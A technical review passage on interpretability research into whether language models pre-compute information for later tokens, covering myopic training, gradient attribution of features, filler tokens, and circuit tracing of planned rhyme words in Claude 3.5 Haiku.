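*Twin Networks* adds a reward for representing later words. Wu and colleagues instead removed the reward for preparation that ordinary next-token training already contains, and measured how much worse the models became. On ordinary text, a small model became only slightly worse. Performance dropped more for larger models, and dropped very sharply on tasks that are much easier with preparation.

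### How later losses reward preparation

Wu and colleagues designed the experiment to distinguish pre-caching, in which later losses shape what a position computes, from breadcrumbs, in which features computed to predict the next token also happen to be useful at later positions. Both could produce the same hidden states in a finished model, so the researchers changed the training instead.

The training gradient is a sum of terms $\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$, one for each pair of positions with $j \ge i$. Each term adjusts the computation at position $i$ to lower the loss at position $j$. For three positions in "Madison Square Garden is located in New York City", the pairs are:

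| | Loss on "New" | Loss on "York" | Loss on "City" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at "in" | Diagonal | Off-diagonal | Off-diagonal |
| Computation at "New" | None | Diagonal | Off-diagonal |
| Computation at "York" | None | None | Diagonal |

The diagonal terms improve each position's own prediction, and the off-diagonal terms reward pre-caching.

*Myopic training* removes the off-diagonal terms. The model still attends to earlier positions, but training blocks the gradient from flowing back into their hidden states, so the loss on "York" can't change what the model computes at "in". That loss can still change the weights that turn the hidden state at "in" into a key and a value, because Wu and colleagues count this step as part of the computation at the later position. A myopic model can therefore still learn to use any breadcrumbs in the earlier hidden states.

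Even in these training runs, a feature can appear at positions where it is useful only later, because all positions share weights and the feature helps predict the next token at other positions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* treats this effect as a separate part of the gradient.

### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

Wu and colleagues call a model's weights $\tilde\theta$ myopic if no other weights would predict the next token better at the current position, given the states that $\tilde\theta$ produces at earlier positions:

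$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \ldots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

The last argument of $\ell_i$ is the weights at position $i$, and the others are the weights at the positions before it. The *myopia gap* is the difference in total loss between the best myopic model and the best model of any kind:

$$\text{gap} = \min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}} \ell(\tilde\theta) \;-\; \min_{\theta}\, \ell(\theta)$$

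The gap measures how much the architecture needs later losses to shape earlier computation in order to do well on the data. It depends only on the architecture and the data, so it doesn't describe what any particular trained model does.

The paper proves that myopic training converges to a myopic model under certain conditions. One condition is that the loss is strongly convex, which implies a single minimum. Neural networks don't meet this condition, so the theorem gives a reason to expect the method to work on them but doesn't guarantee it.

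Ignoring later tokens improves predictions by letting each position devote all its computation to the next token. It also harms them, because later positions have less useful information to read from earlier ones. The myopia gap is the harm minus the benefit, so a small gap doesn't show that the ordinary model gives up little next-token accuracy to prepare. For example, a benefit of 0.30 and a harm of 0.32 give a gap of 0.02, and so do a benefit of 0.01 and a harm of 0.03. The ordinary model gives up far more accuracy in the first case.

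Measuring the benefit exactly would take a separate training run for every position. Wu and colleagues instead define the *local myopia bonus* of a particular model with weights $\theta^*$:

$$\hat c(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta}\; \sum_i \Big[\ell_i(\theta^*, \ldots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \ldots, \theta^*, \theta)\Big]$$

The bonus is the improvement available if each position used the best weights for its own prediction while still reading earlier states from the ordinary model. A large bonus would show that the model sacrifices accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones. The model could still be preparing if the bonus were small, because preparation may use capacity that the next prediction doesn't need.

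### A task that requires preparation

To check that myopic training does what it should, Wu and colleagues built a task in which preparation makes a large difference. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct output is

$$y_n = \begin{cases} x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0 \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1 \end{cases}$$

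The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is useless at position $n$, but it is part of the answer at each of the next ten positions where the switch is on. A transformer with two layers could solve the task in either of these ways:

| Step | Pre-caching | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Compute $\sin(10x_n)$ | Nothing |
| Attention in layer 2 | Read ten finished sines | Read ten raw numbers |
| MLP in layer 2 | Output their sum, or $x_n$ | Compute ten sines and output their sum, or $x_n$ |

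Brute force is much harder for a small network than pre-caching, because in the last step a single layer has to compute a nonlinear function of ten variables. With pre-caching, each nonlinear function that a layer has to compute takes only one number as input.

The researchers trained two-layer models on 30 million sequences of 64 positions. The table gives the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less than squared error does, divided by $p$ to make the columns comparable. A model that always answered zero when the sum was due would score 1.26.

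| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models nearly solve the task, while the myopic ones do little or no better than always answering zero. Linear probes on the ordinary models show why. After layer 1, the state at position $n$ encodes $\sin(10x_n)$ but none of the earlier sines. After layer 2, it also encodes the ten earlier ones, all along a single direction, as expected if the model stores their sum. The correlations in the myopic models suggest a crude version of brute force.

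The probes couldn't have computed the sines themselves, because they are linear and the correlation between $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ is below $10^{-20}$. Few probing studies of language can rule out this possibility so clearly.

At $p = 0.01$, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). The ordinary model still learned to compute the sine at every position. Training can therefore reward preparation that usually goes unused, as long as it interferes little with the current prediction.

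This task also shows that a model can prepare for later outputs even when its local myopia bonus is small. The ordinary model at $p = 0.3$ clearly does so, but its bonus can be at most 0.0030 on the table's scale because the loss can't fall below zero.

However, the model prepares here by storing a processed version of a number it has already read, not by predicting any later input. The numbers are independent, so nothing in the state at position $n$ could help to predict $x_{n+1}$. Pre-caching in this sense can be as simple as carrying a subject's grammatical number forward to its verb, as one unit in the Italian LSTMs does.

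### GPT-2 on ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained each model from random weights, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The training data was 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. To estimate the local myopia bonus, they trained a "locally myopic" model, which reads the trained ordinary model's hidden states at earlier positions instead of its own. The last model in the table can't use earlier positions, so it predicts the next token from only the current token and its position.

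| Model | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gives the true token a probability about 11% lower, on geometric average, than the ordinary model does. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model gets 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, even though its training never rewarded a position for being useful to later ones. This is the paper's main evidence that breadcrumbs explain most of the information that small models pass to later positions.

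The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so the ordinary model seems to give up very little next-token accuracy to prepare for later tokens. This estimate is probably somewhat low, because the definition requires the best possible weights and the researchers used weights from a single pass through the data. The paper also doesn't report how much results vary across training runs, so the difference could partly be noise.

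The loss at each position supports the idea that ordinary training gives up some accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. On a 100,000-token sample from a collection of books, the myopic model had a lower loss than the ordinary one at the start of a sequence, but soon had a higher loss. At the start there is little earlier text, so the lack of prepared information does no harm, and the myopic model benefits from using all its computation for the next token. Over the whole sample, the loss was 4.77 for the myopic model and 4.67 for the ordinary one.

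A gap of 0.12 shows that GPT-2 can do nearly as well without preparation, but ordinary GPT-2 may still prepare. For example, it might prepare for "York" at "in", while the myopic model works it out only at "New". Their losses could still be almost equal, so the myopia gap would be close to zero.

Preparation can also matter for a few tokens without having much effect on the average loss. If a lack of preparation raised the loss by 2 on one token in a hundred, the average would rise by only 0.02. Rhymes are a candidate because they are rare in web text and there is separate evidence that larger models plan them.

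The training set-up may also have kept the gap small. A sequence of 64 tokens contains only a few sentences, so information at one position has little chance to become useful much later. The models were also trained on only about 300 million tokens, between two and three per parameter, so they may not have learned the more complicated patterns for which preparation would help most.

### Multiplication and filler tokens

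The same GPT-2 architecture depends far more on preparation when it has to multiply. Wu and colleagues trained it on 10 million multiplication problems, with one token per digit, the lowest digit first, and each number padded with zeros to a fixed length. For 73 × 45 = 3285, the model reads "3 7 0 0" and "5 4 0 0" and has to write "5 8 2 3" followed by four zeros. The table gives the share of problems for which the model got every digit of the answer right.

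| Digits in the two numbers | Ordinary | Myopic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 and 5 | 100% | 70% |
| 4 and 8 | 99% | 26% |
| 7 and 4 | 96% | 60% |
| 6 and 5 | 59% | 27% |
| 8 and 8 | 0% | 0% |

The difference appears on problems that are hard enough to need preparation but not too hard for the ordinary model. So the gap depends on the text as well as the architecture, as the definition implies, and the small gap on MS MARCO does not mean that the architecture always has a small gap.

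The added zeros allow a more specific test. Once the model has read "5 4" in the example, it has both numbers and the next few tokens are easy to predict, so it could use the computation at these positions to start the multiplication. To test this, the researchers limited the numbers to five digits and padded them with zeros to a length of five or ten.

Longer padding helped the ordinary model, which then got at least 99% of the problems right for every combination of lengths. It hurt the myopic model, whose accuracy on two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic training doesn't reward computing the product while the next token is a zero, and that the longer input makes it harder to attend to the right digits. They didn't test the second part. They also suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, since everything such a model computes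 at a position would be for predicting the next token. The multiplication results indicate that these models could be much less accurate on some tasks.

Meaningless filler also helps some very large models that were trained in the ordinary way. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer maths problems without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem. Weaker models gained little or nothing, with Claude Haiku 3.5 going from 12.1% to 12.9%.

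Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a larger effect in DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61% with filler between the question and the answer. They also tested whether the model uses what it computes at the filler tokens, on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" They replaced the keys and values at 100 filler dots with those from a question that added the same number to a different fact. The other question's answer moved from about 96th place in the model's ranking to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

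Later losses needn't have taught the model to do sums at filler positions, even though these sums don't help predict another dot and so look like pre-caching. Using the logit lens, Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values of the equations appear at filler positions in the same order across layers as they do at the answer position when there is no filler. Since all positions share the same weights, the model may just be running the computation it learned for answering immediately. In the small multiplication model, shared weights were evidently not enough for this kind of reuse, because the myopic version got no benefit from the zeros. Training a large model myopically would show whether the same is true at scale.

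### Larger models

Wu and colleagues also compared myopic and ordinary training on eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From the 70-million model upwards, the gap in loss between the two grew with model size. They conclude that preparation is no longer negligible in the largest models, which are "planning for the future" in a way that small ones can't. Hanna and Ameisen also find more planning in larger models, but they only count it as planning if the model represents a specific later token and that representation shapes the words before it. A larger gap in loss could come entirely from better summaries of earlier text.

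The Pythia runs are also harder to interpret than the GPT-2 runs because they started from the published checkpoints, which had already had ordinary training, rather than from random weights. The researchers had too little data to train the larger models from scratch. They trained each model further on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile, once with the off-diagonal terms and once without.

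The gap may be too small because the myopic versions may still contain prepared features from their original training, which nothing in myopic training specifically removes. It may also be too large, because these versions had only 640 million tokens to adapt to a new objective, while the ordinary versions continued with the old one. If larger models rely more on prepared features at the start, the change may set them back further, even if they could eventually learn to do without these features. Learning rates and batch sizes also differed between model sizes, although they were the same for both kinds of training at any given size. The growing gap is therefore suggestive evidence that preparation matters more in larger models, but its size is a poor measure of how much those models need it.

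Wu and colleagues split the gradient at checkpoints from the original training of Pythia-410M into diagonal and off-diagonal parts, and found that the diagonal part was consistently larger. The gradient therefore mostly pushed the model to improve each position's own prediction. However, the size of a gradient doesn't show how much it contributes to the final model, because small changes in a consistent direction can add up.

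Nobody seems to have published a myopic training run on a language model larger than 2.8 billion parameters, or one from random weights at that size. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* reran the experiment with tiny models on children's stories and found a much larger gap of 0.76, but its method also stopped later losses from training the weights that produce earlier keys and values. Wu and colleagues' version allows this, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

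*The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports a related test on a model that runs its layers several times. The first pass writes the model's only memory of the full text, which all later passes read. Blocking the gradient through this memory made predictions worse, and some training runs collapsed. The result shows that this design needs that gradient, but an ordinary transformer doesn't depend on a single shared memory in the same way.

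Monea and colleagues ran experiments closer to ordinary language modelling, with 20 billion training tokens and sequences of 4,096 tokens, and they kept the off-diagonal terms. The advantage of their two-slot design over a standard transformer grew from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.7 billion. This resembles the trend in the Pythia models, but the growth seems to come from the design's extra computation, because the advantage over the control with the same extra computation was between 0.019 and 0.021 at every size.

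That is about the same as GPT-2's local myopia bonus of 0.02, which also estimates how much next-token accuracy a model loses because its states must serve later positions too. The match may be a coincidence, given how different the experiments are. Still, larger models could depend more on preparation without losing more next-token accuracy, since they have more capacity to spare at each position.

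## Tracing which part of the training signal creates a feature

Myopic training shows how much worse a whole model performs when later losses can't shape earlier computation, but not which features depend on those losses. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) developed a way to attribute a single feature to different parts of the training signal. They studied features that don't help predict the next token, which nothing in next-token training seems to encourage.

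### Three routes to a feature

Let $h$ be the hidden state at position $i$ after some layer, and $\ell_j$ the loss at position $j$. Write $\ell_j^{\text{stop}}$ for the same loss when training treats $h$ as a constant, so that no gradient flows back through it. The total gradient is then the sum of three components:

$$\sum_j \nabla_\theta \ell_j = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta\ell_i - \nabla_\theta\ell_i^{\text{stop}}}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell_j - \nabla_\theta\ell_j^{\text{stop}}\big]}_{\text{pre-cached}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla_\theta\ell_j^{\text{stop}}}_{\text{shared}}$$

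Each subtraction leaves only the part of the gradient that passes through $h$. If $h$ is the state at "in" in "Madison Square Garden is located in New York City", the direct component comes from the loss on "New". The pre-cached component comes from the losses on "York" and "City", which reach "in" through attention. The shared component is the rest of the gradient, which bypasses this state but can still change it because every position uses the same weights. A model that learns to identify a landmark's city at other positions, or in other texts, will probably do so at "in" too.

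The shared component includes both the next-token losses and the later losses that act on other positions. If later losses teach the model to compute a feature at position 12, and the same weights then compute it at position 5, this counts as shared in a measurement at position 5. A large shared component is therefore not evidence for either breadcrumbs or pre-caching.

### Adding up the influence over a training run

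If a feature has direction $w$, its value in a state is the dot product $w \cdot h$. Rofin and colleagues measure how far this value is from its final one after $t$ training steps:

$$R_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w\cdot h_{\theta_t} - w\cdot h_{\theta^*}\big)^2$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights at step $t$ and $\theta^*$ the final weights. The influence of a gradient component $G$ is $I_t(G) = \nabla_\theta R_t \cdot G$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta G$, which lowers $R_t$ by about $\eta I_t(G)$. Since $R$ is zero at the end of training, the reductions must add up to its starting value:

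$$R_0 \approx \eta \sum_t \big[I_t(\text{direct}) + I_t(\text{pre-cached}) + I_t(\text{shared})\big]$$

Suppose a feature's value rises from 0 to 2 during training, so $R_0 = 2$. The direct component might contribute 1.5, the shared component 0.7, and the pre-cached component −0.2. The pre-cached contribution is negative because that component pushed the feature away from its final value.

The formula holds for plain gradient descent, but the models were trained with Adam, a common optimiser that averages recent gradients and scales the step for each weight. The researchers kept a separate average for each of the three components and applied the same scaling to all of them, so that the components still added up to the actual step.

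The method requires training the model twice. The first run produces the final weights and the probes that define $w$, and the second repeats it exactly, with the same starting weights and order of data, to measure the influences. This takes too much compute for a large language model. The sums also describe only how one run produced a feature, and another run might have produced the same feature without one of the components. To test that, the researchers trained some models myopically, which removes pre-caching, and others with one set of weights before a chosen position and a second set after it, which stops the model from applying what it learns in one part of the text to the other.

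### Two tasks with random beginnings

In the task *Majority*, a sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three and continues with ten copies of whichever token was most frequent, or a random mix if there was a tie. In *Conditioned Majority*, the second half instead repeats the token that most often came right after "A". Information about the earlier random tokens doesn't help a model predict the next random token, so storing it during the first half is useful only for predicting the second half. The table gives two-layer models' accuracy on the first token of the second half, averaged over ten runs.

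| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99% |
| Separate weights for each half | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic, with separate weights | 96% | 76% |

In Conditioned Majority, one layer has to mark each token that follows an "A", and the next layer has to find the marked tokens. The mark never helps at its own position, so the model can learn to compute it only from losses at later positions. In Majority, the most frequent token is directly useful from the start of the second half. The model learns to compute it there and, because the weights are shared, also computes it in the first half. In both tasks, probes had the most trouble finding the relevant feature in the first half when the researchers removed both pre-caching and sharing.

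The influence sums were less clear than these comparisons. With separate weights, they show that pre-caching produced the mark in Conditioned Majority. With ordinary training, no component stood out, and Rofin and colleagues suspect the model learned a shortcut instead of the two-layer solution. So the method doesn't always identify a cause, even on a task this simple.

### Othello squares that don't affect the next move

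In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board. A move traps a line of the opponent's pieces and changes their colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer that learns to predict legal moves from lists of the squares played. The model is not given the board, but probes can decode much of it from the model's hidden states.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reported that such models represent the board incompletely. After fine-tuning to output the board, a model often recovered just enough of it to work out the legal next moves, and tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. Rofin and colleagues looked for the cause of this incompleteness in a six-layer model trained on about five million random games. They counted an occupied square as relevant if changing the colour of its piece would change the set of legal next moves. Probes recovered relevant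 squares better than irrelevant ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each component.

| Component | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

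The direct component strengthens the representation of relevant squares and has no clear effect on the others, which explains why the model represents irrelevant squares less well. It still represents irrelevant squares better than chance because the other two components are positive. By the interval midpoints, sharing contributes about 6.4 of the 7.2 total for these squares and pre-caching 1.8, while the direct component is slightly negative. A square that doesn't matter now may have mattered at the same turn in another game or at a different turn in this one, and the model uses the same weights to compute it each time.

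This is a third reason, besides breadcrumbs and pre-caching, why a state can contain information about the future. The colour of a square that is irrelevant to the next move may decide which moves are legal five turns later, but the model could be computing it at this position mainly because it learned to compute it at other positions.

The figure of 1.8 probably underestimates the importance of pre-caching in OthelloGPT. When the researchers trained the model myopically, training was unstable, the model never matched the ordinary one, and the board was much harder to decode. A likely explanation is that some of the shared influence comes from later losses acting at other positions. The intervals also come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth turn, and the balance between components varied a lot during a game.

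### Children's stories and a much larger myopia gap

Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer language models on 64-token extracts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten runs, the average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The gap of 0.76 means the ordinary models gave the true token, on geometric average, more than twice the probability that the myopic models gave it. The gap in Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, which also used 64-token sequences, was only 0.12.

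A possible cause is the difference, mentioned earlier, in where the two studies block the gradient. When a later position attends to position $j$, it reads a key that the model computes by multiplying the state $h_j$ by a weight matrix $W_K$. With "stop" marking the point where the gradient ends, the two versions are

$$k_j = W_K\,\text{stop}(h_j) \quad\text{(Wu and colleagues)}, \qquad k_j = \text{stop}(W_K h_j) \quad\text{(Rofin and colleagues)}$$

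and the values work the same way. In the second version, the key and value weights learn only from each position's attention to itself, and the later position can adjust only its query and what it does with the values it receives. A model could then do badly even if the earlier states contained all the breadcrumbs it needed, because it couldn't learn to pass them on properly.

No experiment has shown that this explains the difference. The TinyStories models are also much smaller than GPT-2, with states of 128 numbers instead of 768, and they trained on about 65 million tokens instead of 300 million. Preparing for later tokens may also help more in stories about a few named characters than in the passages in MS MARCO. Training the same model on the same stories with both versions would show how much it matters where the block is placed.

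The myopic models seem to have learned simple syntax about as well as the ordinary ones. Scores from linear probes for the ten most common parts of speech and the ten most common grammatical roles, such as subject or object, didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of training. In the ordinary models, direct influence on these features was clearly larger than pre-cached influence at all four layers.

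This partly answers whether syntax features depend on later losses, a question the work on recurrent networks left open. However, the tags describe the word the model has just read. They don't test whether a state records that a verb is still to come or keeps a plural subject's number until its verb, the cases where later losses would be most likely to matter.

The only other feature tested was how far into the original story a token came, which the model had to infer because it saw only an extract. For this feature, pre-cached influence was larger than direct influence in the two middle layers, and it appeared partway through training. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching and simple syntax doesn't. The claim about syntax is well supported for the tags they used. The claim about coherent text is less well supported, because a rough sense of position in a story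 can hardly account for the 0.76 difference in loss, so most of what the myopic models lacked remains unidentified.

### A ratio of later effects to immediate effects

Since nobody can cheaply retrain a large model twice, Rofin and colleagues used a measure that needs only the finished model. They remove a feature from the state at one position, leave the text unchanged, and compare the model's predictions with and without it. Let $d_k$ be the KL divergence between the two predictions for the token at distance $k$. The ratio is

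$$Q(w) = \frac{d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + \cdots}{d_1}$$

Suppose removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.20 and the three after it by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Then $Q = 0.10/0.20 = 0.5$, and the feature mostly affects the next prediction. If the later changes were the same but the next prediction changed by only 0.001, $Q$ would be 100.

The paper derives $Q$ as an approximation to the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, reasoning that if removing a feature raises the loss at some position, that loss would push the model to restore the feature. The derivation assumes that the model's probabilities match those of real text and that the removal is small enough for a linear approximation. $Q$ leaves out the shared component, which was the largest for irrelevant squares in Othello.

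The researchers applied this to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features at layer 15. They removed each feature where it was most active and measured the effects within the next ten tokens. Dropping features with little effect on any prediction left 14,565. The table shows a few of them, including some of the most extreme.

| What the feature responds to | $Q$ |
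|---|---|
| HTML or CSS that refers to scripts and stylesheets | 0.002 |
| The article "An" | 0.011 |
| Poverty and marginalised communities | 0.66 |
| Colons and other punctuation | 757 |
| Software licences and permissions | 1,854 |
| Class and method definitions in programs | 13,711 |

The low value for "An" makes sense, because the word restricts what can come next and matters little after that. Features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure were more common at both extremes. If $Q$ follows a log-normal distribution, one standard deviation multiplies or divides it by about 5.1 for these features and 3.4 for the rest. To sort the features, one language model described each feature and another classified the description.

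Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal text needs more pre-caching because a model must track structure, such as which brackets are open. In support of this, adding high-$Q$ features to the model's states made it write more code and punctuation than average, while adding low-$Q$ features had no such clear effect.

But very large values of $Q$ may reflect how predictable the next token is more than any preparation for later tokens. Code has many almost certain tokens, such as the bracket after a function's name. Removing a feature there barely changes the next prediction, so $d_1$ is close to zero and $Q$ is very large even if the later effects are ordinary. Likewise, $Q$ is tiny if the later tokens are nearly certain. Formal text could therefore produce extreme values at both ends without any special role for pre-caching. The researchers averaged each feature's score over several passages,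 so one passage with a tiny $d_1$ could dominate the average. Comparing passages with equally predictable next tokens would help to separate the two explanations.

### Whether the result supports breadcrumbs

If tokens several positions ahead can be decoded because models pre-cache, the features a decoder relies on should tend to have high $Q$. To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps, much like those in Future Lens, to predict tokens up to five ahead from Gemma's states on text from the Pile. They then measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions each map uses most. This alignment correlated negatively with $Q$ for every map, so the features that best matched the decoders tended to be those that mainly affect the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, since it suggests that later tokens are decodable because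 predicting them takes much the same features as predicting the next one.

The result is evidence against pre-caching as the main reason a linear decoder works on ordinary text. It is much weaker evidence about whether models prepare for later tokens, mostly because the decoder is biased towards next-token features. A linear map can often predict "York" from the features that predict "New", so it will favour those even if the state also contains features prepared for later tokens. Giving the decoder the true next token, as in the conditional probes described earlier, would remove much of this bias.

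Information that the model prepares for later tokens may also be useless to any decoder that has only the state. The sines in Wu and colleagues' synthetic task were useless in this way. An open bracket or a subject's grammatical number is a milder case, since it helps predict a later token mainly once the model has read the words in between. Features like these could have high $Q$ and contribute almost nothing to the linear maps. Rofin and colleagues describe pre-caching and lookahead as separate phenomena, and on that view the lack of a positive correlation can't show that pre-caching is rare.

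The maps are also trained on ordinary text, which rarely calls for planning, so a feature that matters only before a rhyme would hardly affect a map trained on the Pile. The answer may well differ for other tasks and models. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found relatively high information about distant tokens when models had to find paths through a graph. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with size in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 2B would be near the bottom of that size range.

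$Q$ also does not show what created a feature because, as the paper acknowledges, it describes only the region around the finished model. Losses on later tokens may have taught the model a feature that it later began using to predict the next token too, and that feature would now have a low $Q$. In TinyStories, the influence of losses on later tokens on the positional feature did change during training.

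Monea and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence against a strict version of breadcrumbs, in which the best features for the next token are always the best ones for later tokens too. If that version were true, a model would gain nothing by computing the two sets separately, but their two-slot model also beat a version in which later positions could read both slots, even though that version kept twice as much in memory. The difference in loss was between 0.008 and 0.025 across the five sizes, and it was statistically significant in a repeat with three random seeds at 131 million parameters.

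## Circuit tracing of planned words

Choosing words in advance is more useful in rhyming verse than in the ordinary text on which Rofin and colleagues tested their decoders. The last word of a line has to rhyme with an earlier line and also make sense after the words just before it. If a model doesn't account for the rhyme until the end of the line, there may be no word that does both. Circuit tracing has produced good evidence that one model chooses candidate words early and writes towards them. Researchers have found much less planning in smaller models, though the studies also define planning differently.

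### The couplet test

In the couplet test, a model reads the first line of a rhyming couplet and writes the second. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and taking the most probable token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

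They describe two strategies that could produce this line. With *improvisation*, the model writes most of the line without regard to the rhyme and looks for a suitable word only at the end. With *planning*, it picks one or more possible last words before the line begins and writes a line that leads to one of them. The finished couplet could be the same either way, so the test depends on when features for "rabbit" become active and what they affect. The researchers expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model didn't plan, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

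To trace the circuit, the researchers trained a *cross-layer transcoder* with 30 million features. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, it lets each feature contribute to the outputs of MLPs in later layers as well as its own. They then substituted the transcoder for the MLPs to build a *replacement model*. Its output doesn't quite match the original model's, so they added the difference back as a fixed error term for each prompt. They also copied the attention patterns (how much each position attends to each earlier one) from the original run.

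With the attention patterns and normalisation terms fixed, the effect of one feature on another is linear. Hanna and Ameisen, who use the same algorithm, describe how to compute it. If feature $s$ has activity $z_s$ and adds the direction $w_s$ to the hidden state, its direct effect on feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \,(w_s \cdot g_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of $t$'s input with respect to the state that $s$ writes to. An *attribution graph* shows the features as nodes and these effects as links. Researchers start from an output such as "rabbit" and follow the strongest links back to the prompt. The graph describes the replacement model, so they then have to check it by changing the same features in the original.

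### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

In the graph for "rabbit", features for the rhyming sound were active at "it", the end of the first line. These features activated others for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The word features then supported other features at "starving", which raised the score of "rabbit" as the next token. If each word is one token, "rabbit" is at k=7 from the line break. The same word features are also active when the model reads those words.

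Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing features at the line break in the original model. In one set of tests, they kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" fixed and looked only at the ending. In another, they let the model write the whole line and estimated the probability of each last word from 500 samples.

| Change at the line break | Ending after "a starving" | Last word of a new line |
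|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Suppress the rhyming sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
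| Replace the sound with "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The results for "green" are the most informative. "A starving green" makes no sense, and when the earlier words were fixed and the model wrote only the last one, it chose "green" just 17% of the time. When it could write the whole line, it ended with "green" 73% of the time, even though the researchers injected the feature at a third of the strength. It wrote lines that suited the word, such as "freeing it from the garden's green". This suggests that the feature also affected the earlier words, since letting the model rewrite them should not otherwise have helped so much.

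A second graph showed how "rabbit" affects an earlier word. The "rabbit" features at the line break supported features that are active before comparisons, and these made "like" more probable after "His hunger was". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model continued with "a powerful habit" instead. They injected "green" at each token of the text in turn, and only the injection at the line break affected the ending.

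The first row of the table shows that "rabbit" is not yet certain at the line break. Fewer than a quarter of the sampled lines ended with "rabbit", and a third ended with "it", as in "he was gonna stab it". The state seems to contain several candidates, and the random sampling of later tokens helps determine which one ends the line.

These interventions were strong, since suppressing a feature meant setting it to −10 or −15 times its normal activity, well outside its usual range. Like other interventions on a finished model, they also do not show whether the features are breadcrumbs. But the results of suppression, injection and the change to "like" are all consistent with planning, and together they are much better evidence for it than a successful probe.

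### From one couplet to other poems and models

Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. With "green" injected, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so the 70% may include near-synonyms.

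This success rate measures how often the model uses a planned word that the researchers supply, but not how often it chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. They call the published cases existence proofs and acknowledge that the selection is biased towards what their tools can detect.

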